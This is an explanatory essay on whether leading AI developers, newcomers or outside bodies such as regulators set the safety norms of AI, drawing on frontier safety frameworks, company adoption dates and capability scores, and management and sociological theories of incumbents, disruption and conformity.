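# Who sets the safety norms of a technology: leading firms or newcomers?

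## What it means to set a safety norm, and who counts as a newcomer in AI

A safety norm is a practice that firms in an industry expect of one another to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. In artificial intelligence (AI) these norms are new, and companies still disagree about many of them, such as whether to test if a new model could help someone build a weapon, and whether to hold the model back if it could. When a technology changes this fast, its safety norms may come from the leading firms, from newcomers who ignore or change what the leaders do, or from an outside body such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

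Who sets the norms determines how much a few careful firms can achieve. If followers copy the leaders, good practice at two or three companies can raise standards across an industry. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, hoped for this when it published its first policy on severe risks. It wrote that if other leading laboratories adopted the same standard, there might be a "race to the top", in which companies had to solve safety problems before they could build stronger models. By April 2026 the company was less hopeful. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. The company also has an interest in this argument, because a company that wants to keep building has a reason to think that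 stopping alone would do no good.

The least careful firm can contribute most of the risk of a disaster. Suppose five companies each build a model capable of causing one. Four of them run a 1 percent risk of a disaster in a given year, and the fifth, which skips most precautions, runs a 10 percent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5 percent. If the four careful companies halved their own risk, the total would fall only to 11.8 percent. If the fifth company instead matched the other four, it would fall to 4.9 percent. These figures are invented, but whenever one firm is much more careless than the rest, raising it to their standard reduces the total risk more than halving theirs does.

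### Frontier models, open weights and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI of its day. This definition follows the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It sets no fixed level of capability, so a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify them. Full open source would normally include the training data and code as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a company can open a private model later, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.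 Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see that they have done so.

How a company releases its model limits which safety practices it can copy from others. A firm that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the product. A firm that publishes its model's weights gives up those controls, so it has to put more of its effort into safety work before release. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek requires its open-weight candidates to be tested without the safeguards that its own website would add, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

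A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has that ability, the company must apply certain safeguards, and under the stricter policies it must stop if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's 2023 version sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework.

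### Four senses of "setting" a norm

When people say a company set a norm, they may mean that it adopted the practice first, that others copied it, that others copied it in substance and not just on paper, or that the practice became law. Each claim needs its own evidence, and safety frameworks are recent enough that we can see what that evidence looks like.

The first company to adopt a safety policy need not have invented it. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also places the first framework in that month. Anthropic's announcement credited the idea to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. So an outside body has a claim to the design, and Anthropic has a claim to the first use. METR has a stake in this history too, but its account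 agrees with Anthropic's.

Being copied is harder to establish. A METR study of August 2024 covered three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by March 2025 METR (2025) listed twelve. The nine later companies may have been imitating the first three, but some may instead have been keeping a promise to governments, because sixteen companies had pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. Better evidence of copying would be borrowed wording, an acknowledgement like the one Anthropic gave to ARC Evals, or adoption by a firm that had made no promise. A promise also does not guarantee adoption. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, found no published framework from the company.

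A company can also copy the form of a practice and leave out most of what made it useful. Comparing the texts catches some of this, because it shows whether the later document makes commitments specific enough to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, so documents of the same type can differ widely in how much they commit a company to do. They also caution that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. A company's conduct is stronger evidence, especially when a promised safeguard was expensive or delayed a product. The record on earlier voluntary promises is mixed. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and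 worst on securing their model weights.

When a practice has become law, the evidence is the statute's text. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for frameworks. To show that Anthropic or any other company set the law, one would also have to trace the legislators' requirements to the company's earlier document and check that the law demands as much as the company had already promised. A law that adopts a weak version of a practice may require much less than the leaders were already doing.

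These senses often don't coincide, since a firm can be first and have no imitators, and a legislature can require something that few firms do. A common practice becomes a norm when a firm that departs from it has to explain itself. Anthropic expressed that kind of expectation early, when it described its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as a unilateral step and wrote that it would like to see all frontier developers adopt one. Outsiders now apply similar pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, advised DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral to publish full frameworks, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, so leading firms can also weaken norms.

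### Incumbents, newcomers, leading developers and fast followers

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology or rival arrives. A newcomer, or entrant, is a firm that enters a market where others are already established. Which term fits a firm depends on the market and the date, and in AI, firms go from newcomer to incumbent within a few years. Google was established and had a large AI research effort when OpenAI started in 2015. By 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, OpenAI was well established itself. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023. That could count as a newcomer setting a norm, because the company was young, or as an industry leader setting one, because its models were among the best available.

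It is clearer to separate a company's age from its capability. A leading developer is an AI company of any age whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day. A fast follower reproduces the leaders' products soon after them, usually at lower cost. Several Chinese companies that release open-weight models are fast followers. Mozilla estimated that they were about four months behind the best American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Technology giants such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft form a separate group. They are decades old and are incumbents in social media, retail or software, but they adopted frameworks well after the first companies did.

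The table below gives two measures of capability. The first comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer from competing models. The scores work like chess ratings, so under the standard formula, the 79 points between Anthropic and DeepSeek mean that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61 percent of the time. The second is an index of intelligence tests from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). Six developers had a model above 50 points on this index in July 2026. A dash means the source gives no score.

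| Company | Founded | Arena score, March 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | First published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 1,503 | 60 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 1,481 | 59 | December 2023 |
| Google | 1998 | 1,494 | none above 50 | May 2024 |
| Meta | 2004 | – | 51 | February 2025 |
| Amazon | 1994 | – | none above 50 | early 2025 |
| Microsoft | 1975 | – | none above 50 | early 2025 |
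| xAI (later SpaceXAI) | 2023 | 1,495 | 54 | draft in early 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 1,424 | none above 50 | December 2026 |
| Alibaba | 1999 | 1,449 | none above 50 | none by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | – | 51 | none of its own by June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | – | 57 | none by December 2025 |
| Apple | 1976 | – | none above 50 | none by December 2025 |

A company's age does not predict well when it adopted a safety framework. The earliest framework came from a two-year-old company, while Microsoft and Amazon took until 2025. Apple, the second oldest, is not on METR's December 2025 list, although EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unofficial wiki, records that it joined more general voluntary commitments in July 2024. Capability is a somewhat better predictor, since the first three adopters have all been among the most capable. But it does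 not explain xAI, which scored close to Anthropic on Arena and finished its framework almost two years after Anthropic, or Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that ranked third on the July index. Twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from other likely causes, such as the country a firm operates in and the promises it has made to governments.

The capability scores also go out of date quickly. In July, Google had no model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Within three weeks, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index, eight points above Gemini's score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch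 Brief*). Anyone who claims that a leading developer set a norm therefore has to say when the company was leading.

### Three possible answers

If leading developers set the norms, a practice should appear first at companies near the frontier, and then at others that had no reason to adopt it besides the leaders' example. Those later adopters should keep the burdensome parts of the practice. If a leader drops a commitment, its followers should drop it too.

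Newcomers could set norms in two ways. They could undercut the leaders, so that careful companies loosen their rules to keep up, or they could introduce a practice that established firms later accept. The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, who come from Z.ai and from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, may be an early example of the second. It adapts rules that assumed a developer keeps control of its model. It dates from November 2026, which is too recent to show whether leading developers will adopt any of it. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 partly fits the first. As TechNode describes it, the company decides how strictly to treat a release by comparing the model with the strongest existing open-weight and frontier models, so the same model could face lighter rules once rivals have moved ahead.

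Outside bodies may matter more than either leading firms or newcomers. ARC Evals helped develop the first framework, and the UK government published its own list of processes that companies' safety policies might include. Regulators can fine a company, insurers can refuse to cover it, and large customers can decline to buy from it. If this pressure drives companies to adopt safety norms, adoption should cluster around legal deadlines, insurance terms and contracts, regardless of what rivals do, and firms not bound by those laws or contracts should be slow to follow.

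## 1942 to 2023: what management research found about established firms and challengers

Management researchers have studied for decades when newcomers overtake established firms and when they don't. If their theories can explain who wins a market after a change in technology, they may also help predict who sets the technology's safety norms. But the main theories are about sales, market share and survival, not safety, so anything they imply about safety is an inference that needs to be tested against the history of particular industries.

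### Creative destruction

In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942, third edition 1950), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism grows by constantly replacing its own products, methods and firms, a process he called creative destruction. He thought competition from a new product, technology or type of organization mattered far more than price competition between firms that sold similar things, which most economists of his day studied. He reasoned that the new kind of competition threatens a firm's existence as well as its profits. For example, a small shop had more to fear from a department store or mail-order house than from another small shop.

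Schumpeter wrote that this competition "disciplines before it attacks", so a firm alone in its field may still act as if it had competitors. He also defended some practices that restrict competition, such as patents, temporary secrecy and, in a depression, price agreements. Firms needed such protection to make long-term investments, he argued, much as cars can travel faster because they have brakes. He accepted that cartels could also stop progress, and that the effect depended on how each industry regulated itself.

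Schumpeter drew his evidence from the history of farming, steel, power and transport, and he insisted on judging the process over decades. His account is therefore hard to test, and it doesn't identify which firms will survive a particular change. It suggests that established firms may change their safety practices as soon as they expect a challenger. It also suggests that a safety agreement among leading firms may let them invest in a dangerous technology without a reckless race, or may mainly keep newcomers out.

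### Dominant designs

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback described three phases in the development of a new industry, which Utterback explains in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the "fluid" phase, a few firms sell very different products and change them often. Neither the firms nor their customers are sure what a good product should do. In the "transitional" phase, firms and customers gain experience, sales rise and one design starts to dominate. This dominant design leads to the "specific" phase, in which a few large firms make similar products and compete mainly on price. These firms make only small changes, because altering the product also means altering expensive machinery.

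Early cars ran on gasoline, electricity or steam, and had either tillers or steering wheels. Once the gasoline car became dominant, engineers stopped reconsidering the choice of engine with each new model. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, adds that firms specify performance criteria more clearly as designs become standardized.

Utterback acknowledged that the historical data behind the model were incomplete, and much of the model consists of hypotheses about manufacturing. *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), a review of the empirical work, found that researchers differed on what causes a dominant design and at what level to look for one.

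If safety practices follow the same course as product designs, they should vary widely in the fluid phase and converge once a dominant design emerges. Firms can hardly agree on a test while they disagree about what the product is for. A dominant design makes a common test possible but may also make it hard to change. A weak practice adopted when the design emerged could then outlast a better one that came later.

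### Changes that enhance or destroy competence

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that industries go through long periods of small improvements, interrupted by occasional breakthroughs. Some breakthroughs enhance competence by building on what established firms already know, while others destroy it by making that knowledge much less useful. Tushman and Anderson predicted that after a competence-destroying change, more newcomers would enter the industry and more existing firms would leave. They tested these ideas on airlines, Portland cement and minicomputers. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, their basic hypotheses held up, although the airlines had gone through no competence-destroying change.

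A second article, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990), comes closest to the question of who sets a norm. Anderson and Tushman predicted that newcomers would start the dominant design, or industry standard, after a competence-destroying change, and that established firms would start it after a competence-enhancing one. They studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They found that the type of firm that started the standard did depend on how the change affected existing competence. The original breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the best technology of its day. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard usually emerged.

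By analogy, we would expect established firms to set the safety norms when their safety knowledge remains useful, and newcomers to have a better chance when it does not. A new technology may affect a firm's safety knowledge differently from its other knowledge. Electric motors make much of a carmaker's engine expertise less valuable, but its knowledge of how to protect passengers in a crash still applies. Self-driving software raises problems that crash tests were not designed to address, such as whether the car will recognize a pedestrian. The 1990 findings also suggest that the safety practice an industry settles on may be weaker than the best one available.

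### Changes in how the parts fit together

Some changes that look minor still ruin established firms. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explained this by separating knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together, which they called architectural knowledge. A company that makes large ceiling fans, for example, already knows the main parts of a portable fan, which also has a blade, a motor and a control system. It may not know how those parts work together in a portable fan, where they are smaller and closer together and affect one another in new ways.

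Henderson and Clark argued that a firm gradually builds its architectural knowledge into its routines. The motor and blade teams meet every week because their parts interact, and engineers learn which information they can ignore. These habits save time while the design is stable, but they can hide a change in the links between parts, because people keep talking to the usual colleagues about the usual problems. The firm has to notice that its knowledge is out of date, then work out which parts to replace. A newcomer also has to learn the new architecture but has no old routines to undo.

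Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They collected the research costs and sales of every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technologies hardly changed in that time, but the way the parts fitted together changed in four waves, and each time a new entrant took the lead. In one wave, makers moved from machines that pressed the mask against the wafer to machines that left a small gap between them. This is strong evidence about one industry, but Henderson and Clark chose that industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect.

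One of their smaller examples is closer to safety. In the 1970s a carmaker's engineers used their normal methods to design a hood in a new, lighter steel, and in testing it shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with the old steel, although nobody knew quite why. A safety procedure could fail in the same way. An experienced firm might check every part as it always had and miss a danger that came from a new interaction between parts, while its good record made everyone more confident. A newcomer wouldn't have that false confidence, but might discover the danger only through an accident.

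### Disruption and the disk-drive industry

In his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen examined why well-managed companies lose their lead. His main evidence, reviewed in *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), came from makers of computer disk drives. Established firms tended to be first to market with innovations that improved what their existing customers already valued, such as storage capacity, and to keep their position. Newcomers led when an innovation offered something else, such as a smaller, lighter and more rugged drive, and established firms then often struggled or failed. The pattern recurred over several generations of drives.

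The explanation depends on products improving faster than customers' needs grow. In an invented example, most customers need 100 units of storage this year, and 10 percent more each year. An established firm sells a drive with 120 units, a newcomer sells a smaller drive with 40, and both drives improve by 40 percent a year. After four years, most customers need about 146 units. The newcomer's drive now holds about 154, and the established firm's holds about 461, more than three times what most customers need. The newcomer can therefore compete without matching the established firm's capacity, because once both drives hold enough, customers may choose the one that is smaller or cheaper.

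Established firms could make the smaller drive too, but their best customers had no use for the inferior product. Interviews with disk-drive managers showed that companies gave priority to projects with high margins, large markets and customers they could identify, even when senior managers wanted to enter the new market. Later mathematical work by Ron Adner and Peter Zemsky helped to explain what happens as the cheap product improves. The newcomer can earn more by moving into better markets, and the established firm by retreating to the most demanding customers.

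A disruptive innovation, in this sense, is a product that starts out worse on the usual measures but offers something that a neglected group of customers wants. A low-end disruption begins with the least demanding customers of an existing market, as discount stores did. A new-market disruption begins with people who weren't buying at all. The same innovation can disrupt one firm and help another. Catalogue retailers could use the internet to do more of what they already did, but ordinary stores couldn't easily use it to cut their costs.

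This explanation differs from Tushman and Anderson's, as Christensen and his co-author Joseph Bower said in a 1996 footnote that Danneels quotes in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*. They had seen established firms lead even competence-destroying changes, often at great cost, when existing customers needed the new technology. Individual cases can't always settle such disagreements. Christensen and colleagues explain the radio maker RCA's defeat by Sony through the customers each company sought. RCA used transistors in products for its existing markets, while Sony sold pocket radios to teenagers. Henderson and Clark use the same defeat as an example of a firm that understood the parts but failed with the new way of arranging them.

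Extended to safety, Christensen's theory implies that a low-end newcomer may leave out protections that its first customers won't pay for. It should add them later if it moves up to customers who insist on them. But where buyers already value safety, established firms should be good at providing it, because the theory expects them to be good at improving products for existing customers. Danneels, for example, lists crash safety among the things that car buyers weigh against price, speed and styling. The theory explains less when a product mainly endangers people who didn't buy it, because neither type of firm earns much by protecting them. Firms may then act for other reasons, such as status, conformity or regulation.

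### Tests and corrections

Danneels argued in 2004 that Christensen had given no clear criteria for telling a disruptive technology from any other. Amazon, for example, started in the mainstream market, and DVDs had better pictures than videocassettes from the beginning. Danneels also objected that Christensen's case studies covered only disruptive technologies that succeeded, although others, such as the Iridium satellite phone system, had failed. Researchers who look only at successes cannot tell how often an inferior newcomer goes on to win.

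The evidence for the other theories has a similar weakness. *Assembling the elephant* (Chesbrough, 2001) reviewed 16 studies of how technical change affects established firms. Each study was convincing about its own cases, but they used different definitions and offered different causal explanations, and most of their evidence came from the United States. It was unclear how far the results applied elsewhere.

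In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh surveyed and interviewed experts on 77 cases from Christensen's own work, and concluded that many did not fit his theory's conditions and predictions. They recommended that managers use the theory as one perspective among several. The sociologist Ezra Zuckerman replied that even without the condition that products outgrow customers' needs, the theory could help explain why established firms are vulnerable. A 2011 study by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that established firms introduced potentially disruptive technologies as often as newcomers did, and that these technologies rarely disrupted firms. Disruption was more likely when the new technology was cheaper.

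In their 2018 restatement, Christensen and colleagues accepted that the early theory had described a correlation without explaining it, and that some established firms had survived by setting up separate units for the new business. They also defended the theory's power to predict. Four of the six industry forecasts in a 2004 book by Christensen and other co-authors were, by the restatement's count, consistent with what happened. Michael Raynor used the theory to classify 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel without knowing how they had ended, and it improved predictions of which survived. Raynor's test is better evidence than explaining old cases in hindsight, but only about 10 percent of the ventures, or roughly five, survived, and survival is a crude measure of disruption.

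Other researchers looked at why established firms so often survive. Hill and Rothaermel (2003), in *The performance of incumbent firms in the face of radical technological innovation*, wrote that established firms tend to decline after a radical technological change, but with exceptions. Their explanations for the exceptions included investment in basic research, experience with earlier changes, spare resources, and assets that remain useful with the new technology, according to Carter's (2020) summary in *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*. A sales network is one such asset. J.P. Eggers and K. Francis Park reviewed the research again in 2018 and advised scholars to stop looking for a single theory. Carter agreed that no adequate general theory had emerged, but thought that researchers had paid too much attention to what firms have and too little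 to what their managers decide.

Later evidence also favors the established firms. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, followed 58 firms in six industries from 1990 to 2020. He chose firms that led each industry before the new technology spread, so their later success or failure did not affect the selection. All of them survived or merged in industries where the technology mainly changed how firms made a product, as biotechnology did for drugs. In industries where it mainly changed how customers used a product, as streaming did for films, most survived but several struggled. The sample consists mostly of well-known American and European companies, which may be more likely to survive than the average firm.

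Established firms often survive by obtaining the new technology from newcomers. Rothaermel gives IBM's move into internet infrastructure as an example, and lists licenses, alliances, joint ventures and acquisitions as the usual means. *Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) describes a similar case at the Italian news publisher GEDI, which first experimented with the internet by itself, then turned to alliances and acquisitions once new rivals such as Google and Facebook had become a threat. Safety practices could spread in the same way. An established firm that buys a newcomer may impose its own rules on it, or adopt the newcomer's practices along with its technology.

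### Do AI fast followers fit the definition?

Christensen and colleagues complain that people use "disruption" for almost any threat to a large company. Chinese companies that release open-weight AI models only partly fit their stricter definition. These companies offer low prices and let customers modify the models, which closed models don't allow. This combination is typical of a disruptive product.

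The quality of their models fits the pattern of disruption less well. A disruptive product starts out too poor for mainstream customers, whereas these companies' models trail the best American ones by only a few months, and Moonshot AI ranked above Meta and xAI on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. The fast followers also compete with the leaders on the same tests and for many of the same tasks. Their users are hard to describe as a neglected fringe, although low prices may attract some people who would otherwise not pay for AI.

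Whether the leaders' models exceed what customers need probably depends on the task. Going by the March 2026 Arena scores, voters would prefer DeepSeek's answer to Anthropic's about 39 percent of the time, so the extra capability may make little difference for many everyday questions. In cybersecurity, where open-weight models lag further behind, customers may still want more than any model can offer. The Arena scores don't measure how much anyone would pay for the better answer.

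The leading AI developers have kept selling smaller, cheaper models alongside their largest ones, whereas Christensen's established firms tend to give up the cheap end of the market. The companies' ages don't match the theory either, since Alibaba, a fast follower, is 16 years older than OpenAI. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so a free model that brings customers to its servers supports its existing business, while the same model takes sales from a company that relies on access fees. The leaders have also kept their lead, which makes the fast followers potential disrupters at most for now.

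A typical low-end newcomer could ignore demanding customers for years, but a fast follower that wants to sell to banks, hospitals and governments soon after the leaders do may have to meet those customers' safety requirements much earlier.

### Predictions for safety norms

The predictions below are inferences from the theories. Several could be true at once, because an industry may lose its technical expertise, gain a low-end challenger and settle on a standard design in the same few years.

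| Theory | Prediction about safety norms | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumpeter: creative destruction | Established firms change their safety practices when they expect a challenger | Changes that come before the challenger has significant sales, with the threat as a stated reason | Changes that come only after lost sales, an accident or a new law |
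| Abernathy and Utterback: dominant design | Practices vary at first and converge once the product does | Common tests that appear soon after a standard design | Firms that agree on practices while their products still differ widely, or never agree |
| Tushman and Anderson: competence | Established firms set the norm if their safety knowledge still applies, and newcomers set it if it does not | Newcomers that copy old practices in the first case and invent the lasting ones in the second | The same type of firm setting the norm in both cases |
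| Anderson and Tushman: the standard lags the frontier | The common practice is weaker than the best firm's practice | Followers that leave out the most costly parts | Followers that match or exceed the first adopter |
| Henderson and Clark: architecture | Experienced firms miss dangers that come from new interactions between familiar parts | Accidents in products whose separate parts had passed the usual checks | Experienced firms that find such dangers before newcomers do |
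| Christensen: low-end disruption | Newcomers leave out protections their first customers won't pay for, and add them as they move up-market | Safeguards that arrive with more demanding customers | Newcomers that start with stricter practices, or stay lax after moving up-market |
| Hill and Rothaermel: surviving incumbents | Established firms keep their influence through assets that newcomers need | Newcomers that accept an established firm's safety rules in a partnership or sale | Newcomers that grow without such partners and keep their own rules |

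## 1971 to 2017: why a firm copies, resists or exploits a safety norm

Sociologists and economists have studied why a firm adopts a practice that someone else invented, a question that theories about which firms win a market do little to answer. Sociologists mostly point to a firm's need for acceptance from customers, regulators and peers, while economists look at what the practice costs and earns. Much of their evidence, like that of the management researchers, comes from outside safety, for example from law firms' choice of specialties.

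### Coercion, imitation and professional training

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field look so much alike. The first is coercion, when a government or a powerful partner demands a practice. The second is imitation, when a firm that doesn't know what works copies one that seems successful. The third is professional training. People who studied at the same schools and belong to the same associations bring the same idea of good practice to each employer.

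A company might therefore test its products for severe risks because a law requires it, because the market leader does it, or because its engineers consider testing part of their job. Outsiders might not be able to tell which reason applies until something changes. If the legislature repeals the law, a company that tested because of it has little reason to continue. A company that copied the leader may stop when the leader stops. A company whose engineers consider testing part of their job should keep testing for as long as those engineers stay and have some influence.

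How similar firms become also depends on the kind of competition they face. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture named after the 1983 article, notes that where competition is fierce and poor performers fail, firms in the same niche become alike anyway. The three causes matter where that pressure is weaker and the firms belong to a well-structured field. Imitation in particular requires success to be ambiguous or hard to predict. Preventing rare disasters fits this condition well, since a company that has never had one can't easily tell whether its precautions worked or it was lucky.

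Powell also listed objections he would raise if he reviewed the article today. The article doesn't explain what happens when the causes conflict, for example when two professions disagree about good practice. Different ranks may also follow different norms, and some practices never become standard. Beckert (2010) likewise observed that this school of sociology pays more attention to how institutions become similar than to how they diverge. The school is therefore better at explaining why a firm copies a safety norm than why it rejects one.

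John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt a formal structure because outsiders expect it, and then keep it separate from their daily work. This may explain why a firm would copy only the form of a practice.

### New practices from the fringe and from the center

In 1991, Huseyin Leblebici and colleagues studied the opposite problem of how an industry's accepted practices change. They found that in US radio broadcasting from 1920 to 1965, radical new practices mostly came from marginal players, such as small independent stations and weaker networks, which had little to lose by breaking with convention. These practices became industry conventions once competitive pressure led the dominant companies to adopt them.

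According to *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, Hardy and Maguire's review of research on who changes an industry's rules, dominant firms have the power to change a practice but usually benefit from it as it is. Firms at the edge of the industry have more reason to want a change, and often more ideas, but they can't easily make anyone follow them. In radio, both groups helped set the norm, with the fringe supplying the new practice and the dominant companies making it standard.

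Dominant organizations sometimes start changes themselves. The chefs who created nouvelle cuisine already had state honors and praise from the Michelin guide, and many of them had picked up new ideas in Japan. Greenwood and Suddaby (2006), in *Institutional entrepreneurship in mature fields*, studied how the five largest accounting firms introduced a new form of organization, which eventually failed. According to Hardy and Maguire, those firms had seen alternatives through their global clients, and their size protected them from regulators. These cases suggest that a leading firm is more likely to invent a norm if it has close contact with another field. A leading technology company might, for instance, borrow a safety practice from aviation or biology.

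In 2011, Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam proposed a general theory of such contests. They described society as made up of "strategic action fields", in which organizations watch one another and share some understanding of the rules. Incumbents are the organizations with the most influence, and the rules tend to reflect their interests. Challengers have less influence and usually go along with the rules, often grudgingly, while they wait for a chance to change them. That chance tends to come from outside, through a crisis in a neighboring field or state intervention. Bodies that oversee the field, such as trade associations, generally help the incumbents.

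Fligstein and McAdam define an incumbent by influence, so a two-year-old company could be one. Under their theory, we should expect challengers to follow a leader's safety norm in calm periods and to attack it after an accident or a change of government. But the theory is general enough to fit almost any history in hindsight, because there is nearly always some outside shock to point to.

### Why the middle conforms

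Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman argued in 2001 that customers choose a supplier in two steps, first deciding which firms are serious candidates and then picking one. *Betrayal as Market Barrier* (Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, 2013) restates the consequences. A high-status firm is sure to be considered, so it feels free to break with convention. A low-status firm has no chance of being considered, so it gains nothing by conforming. A middle-status firm can still win or lose its place among the candidates, so it conforms the most.

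Phillips and Zuckerman tested this in two markets (Stanford GSB, 2001). They followed 516 Silicon Valley law firms over the 50 years to 1996 to see which began practicing family law, a less prestigious specialty than corporate law. They also studied stock analysts' recommendations in 1996. Fewer than 5 percent of these were to sell, partly because analysts feared losing their contacts at the companies they covered, and 85 percent of analysts gave only positive or neutral advice. In both markets, the firms and analysts at the top and bottom of the ranking were the most likely to deviate.

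The unconventional behavior that Phillips and Zuckerman studied isn't evidence that firms at the top and bottom are careless. Handling divorces doesn't make a law firm dangerous, and an analyst who says "sell" may be more honest than the rest. A company that introduces a much stricter safety test is also behaving unconventionally, so their theory predicts that firms at the ends of the ranking will invent safety practices, and reject them, more often than firms in the middle.

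The prediction holds only under certain conditions, which later researchers have often overlooked, according to Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*. The ranking must be stable enough for the top firms to feel secure, but not so stable that no one can fall. Low-ranking firms must also have another audience to turn to. Without one, as Phillips and Zuckerman themselves wrote, outsiders have to conform even more to show that they belong. AI may not meet the stability condition, because the ranking of leading developers can change within weeks.

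Prato and colleagues also found a case where the pattern reversed. They studied conductors of US symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969 and separated earned status from the status that came with nationality. Among German and Austrian conductors, whose nationality gave them high standing, those with middling earned status conformed most, as the original theory predicts, but among all other conductors they conformed least. Prato and colleagues explain that a person from a less respected group has to be careful both at the bottom, to avoid exclusion, and at the top, where success feels insecure. A company from a country whose products foreign buyers distrust might be in a similar position, although the evidence comes from individual musicians.

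High status doesn't always protect a firm from its clients' disapproval. Phillips and colleagues looked at 19 elite law firms in Boston and found that 14 did some family law. Only two seemed to represent individuals in personal injury cases, and both were trial firms that did no corporate deals. In 36 interviews with lawyers, recruiters and corporate clients, the researchers found that clients saw family law as slightly off-brand but personal injury work as disloyal, because it meant suing companies like theirs. They concluded that clients want a firm to be committed to them as well as capable. By the same reasoning, a leading technology company might lose little by dropping a safety report that its customers regard as a formality, but lose many of them by dropping a safeguard that protects their data.

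### Capture and raising rivals' costs

Economists have been more suspicious of firms that support strict rules. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state to obtain subsidies, fix prices, weaken substitutes for its products or keep out new firms. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new major airline since it was created in 1938. Stigler thought industries could do this because a few firms each gain a lot from a favorable rule, while millions of voters each lose too little to study the matter and organize against it.

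Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect the roads. The limits reflected both that purpose and the interests of powerful groups. States allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, but also where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucking. Stigler accepted that some regulation is forced on an industry against its will, so a firm's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is bad.

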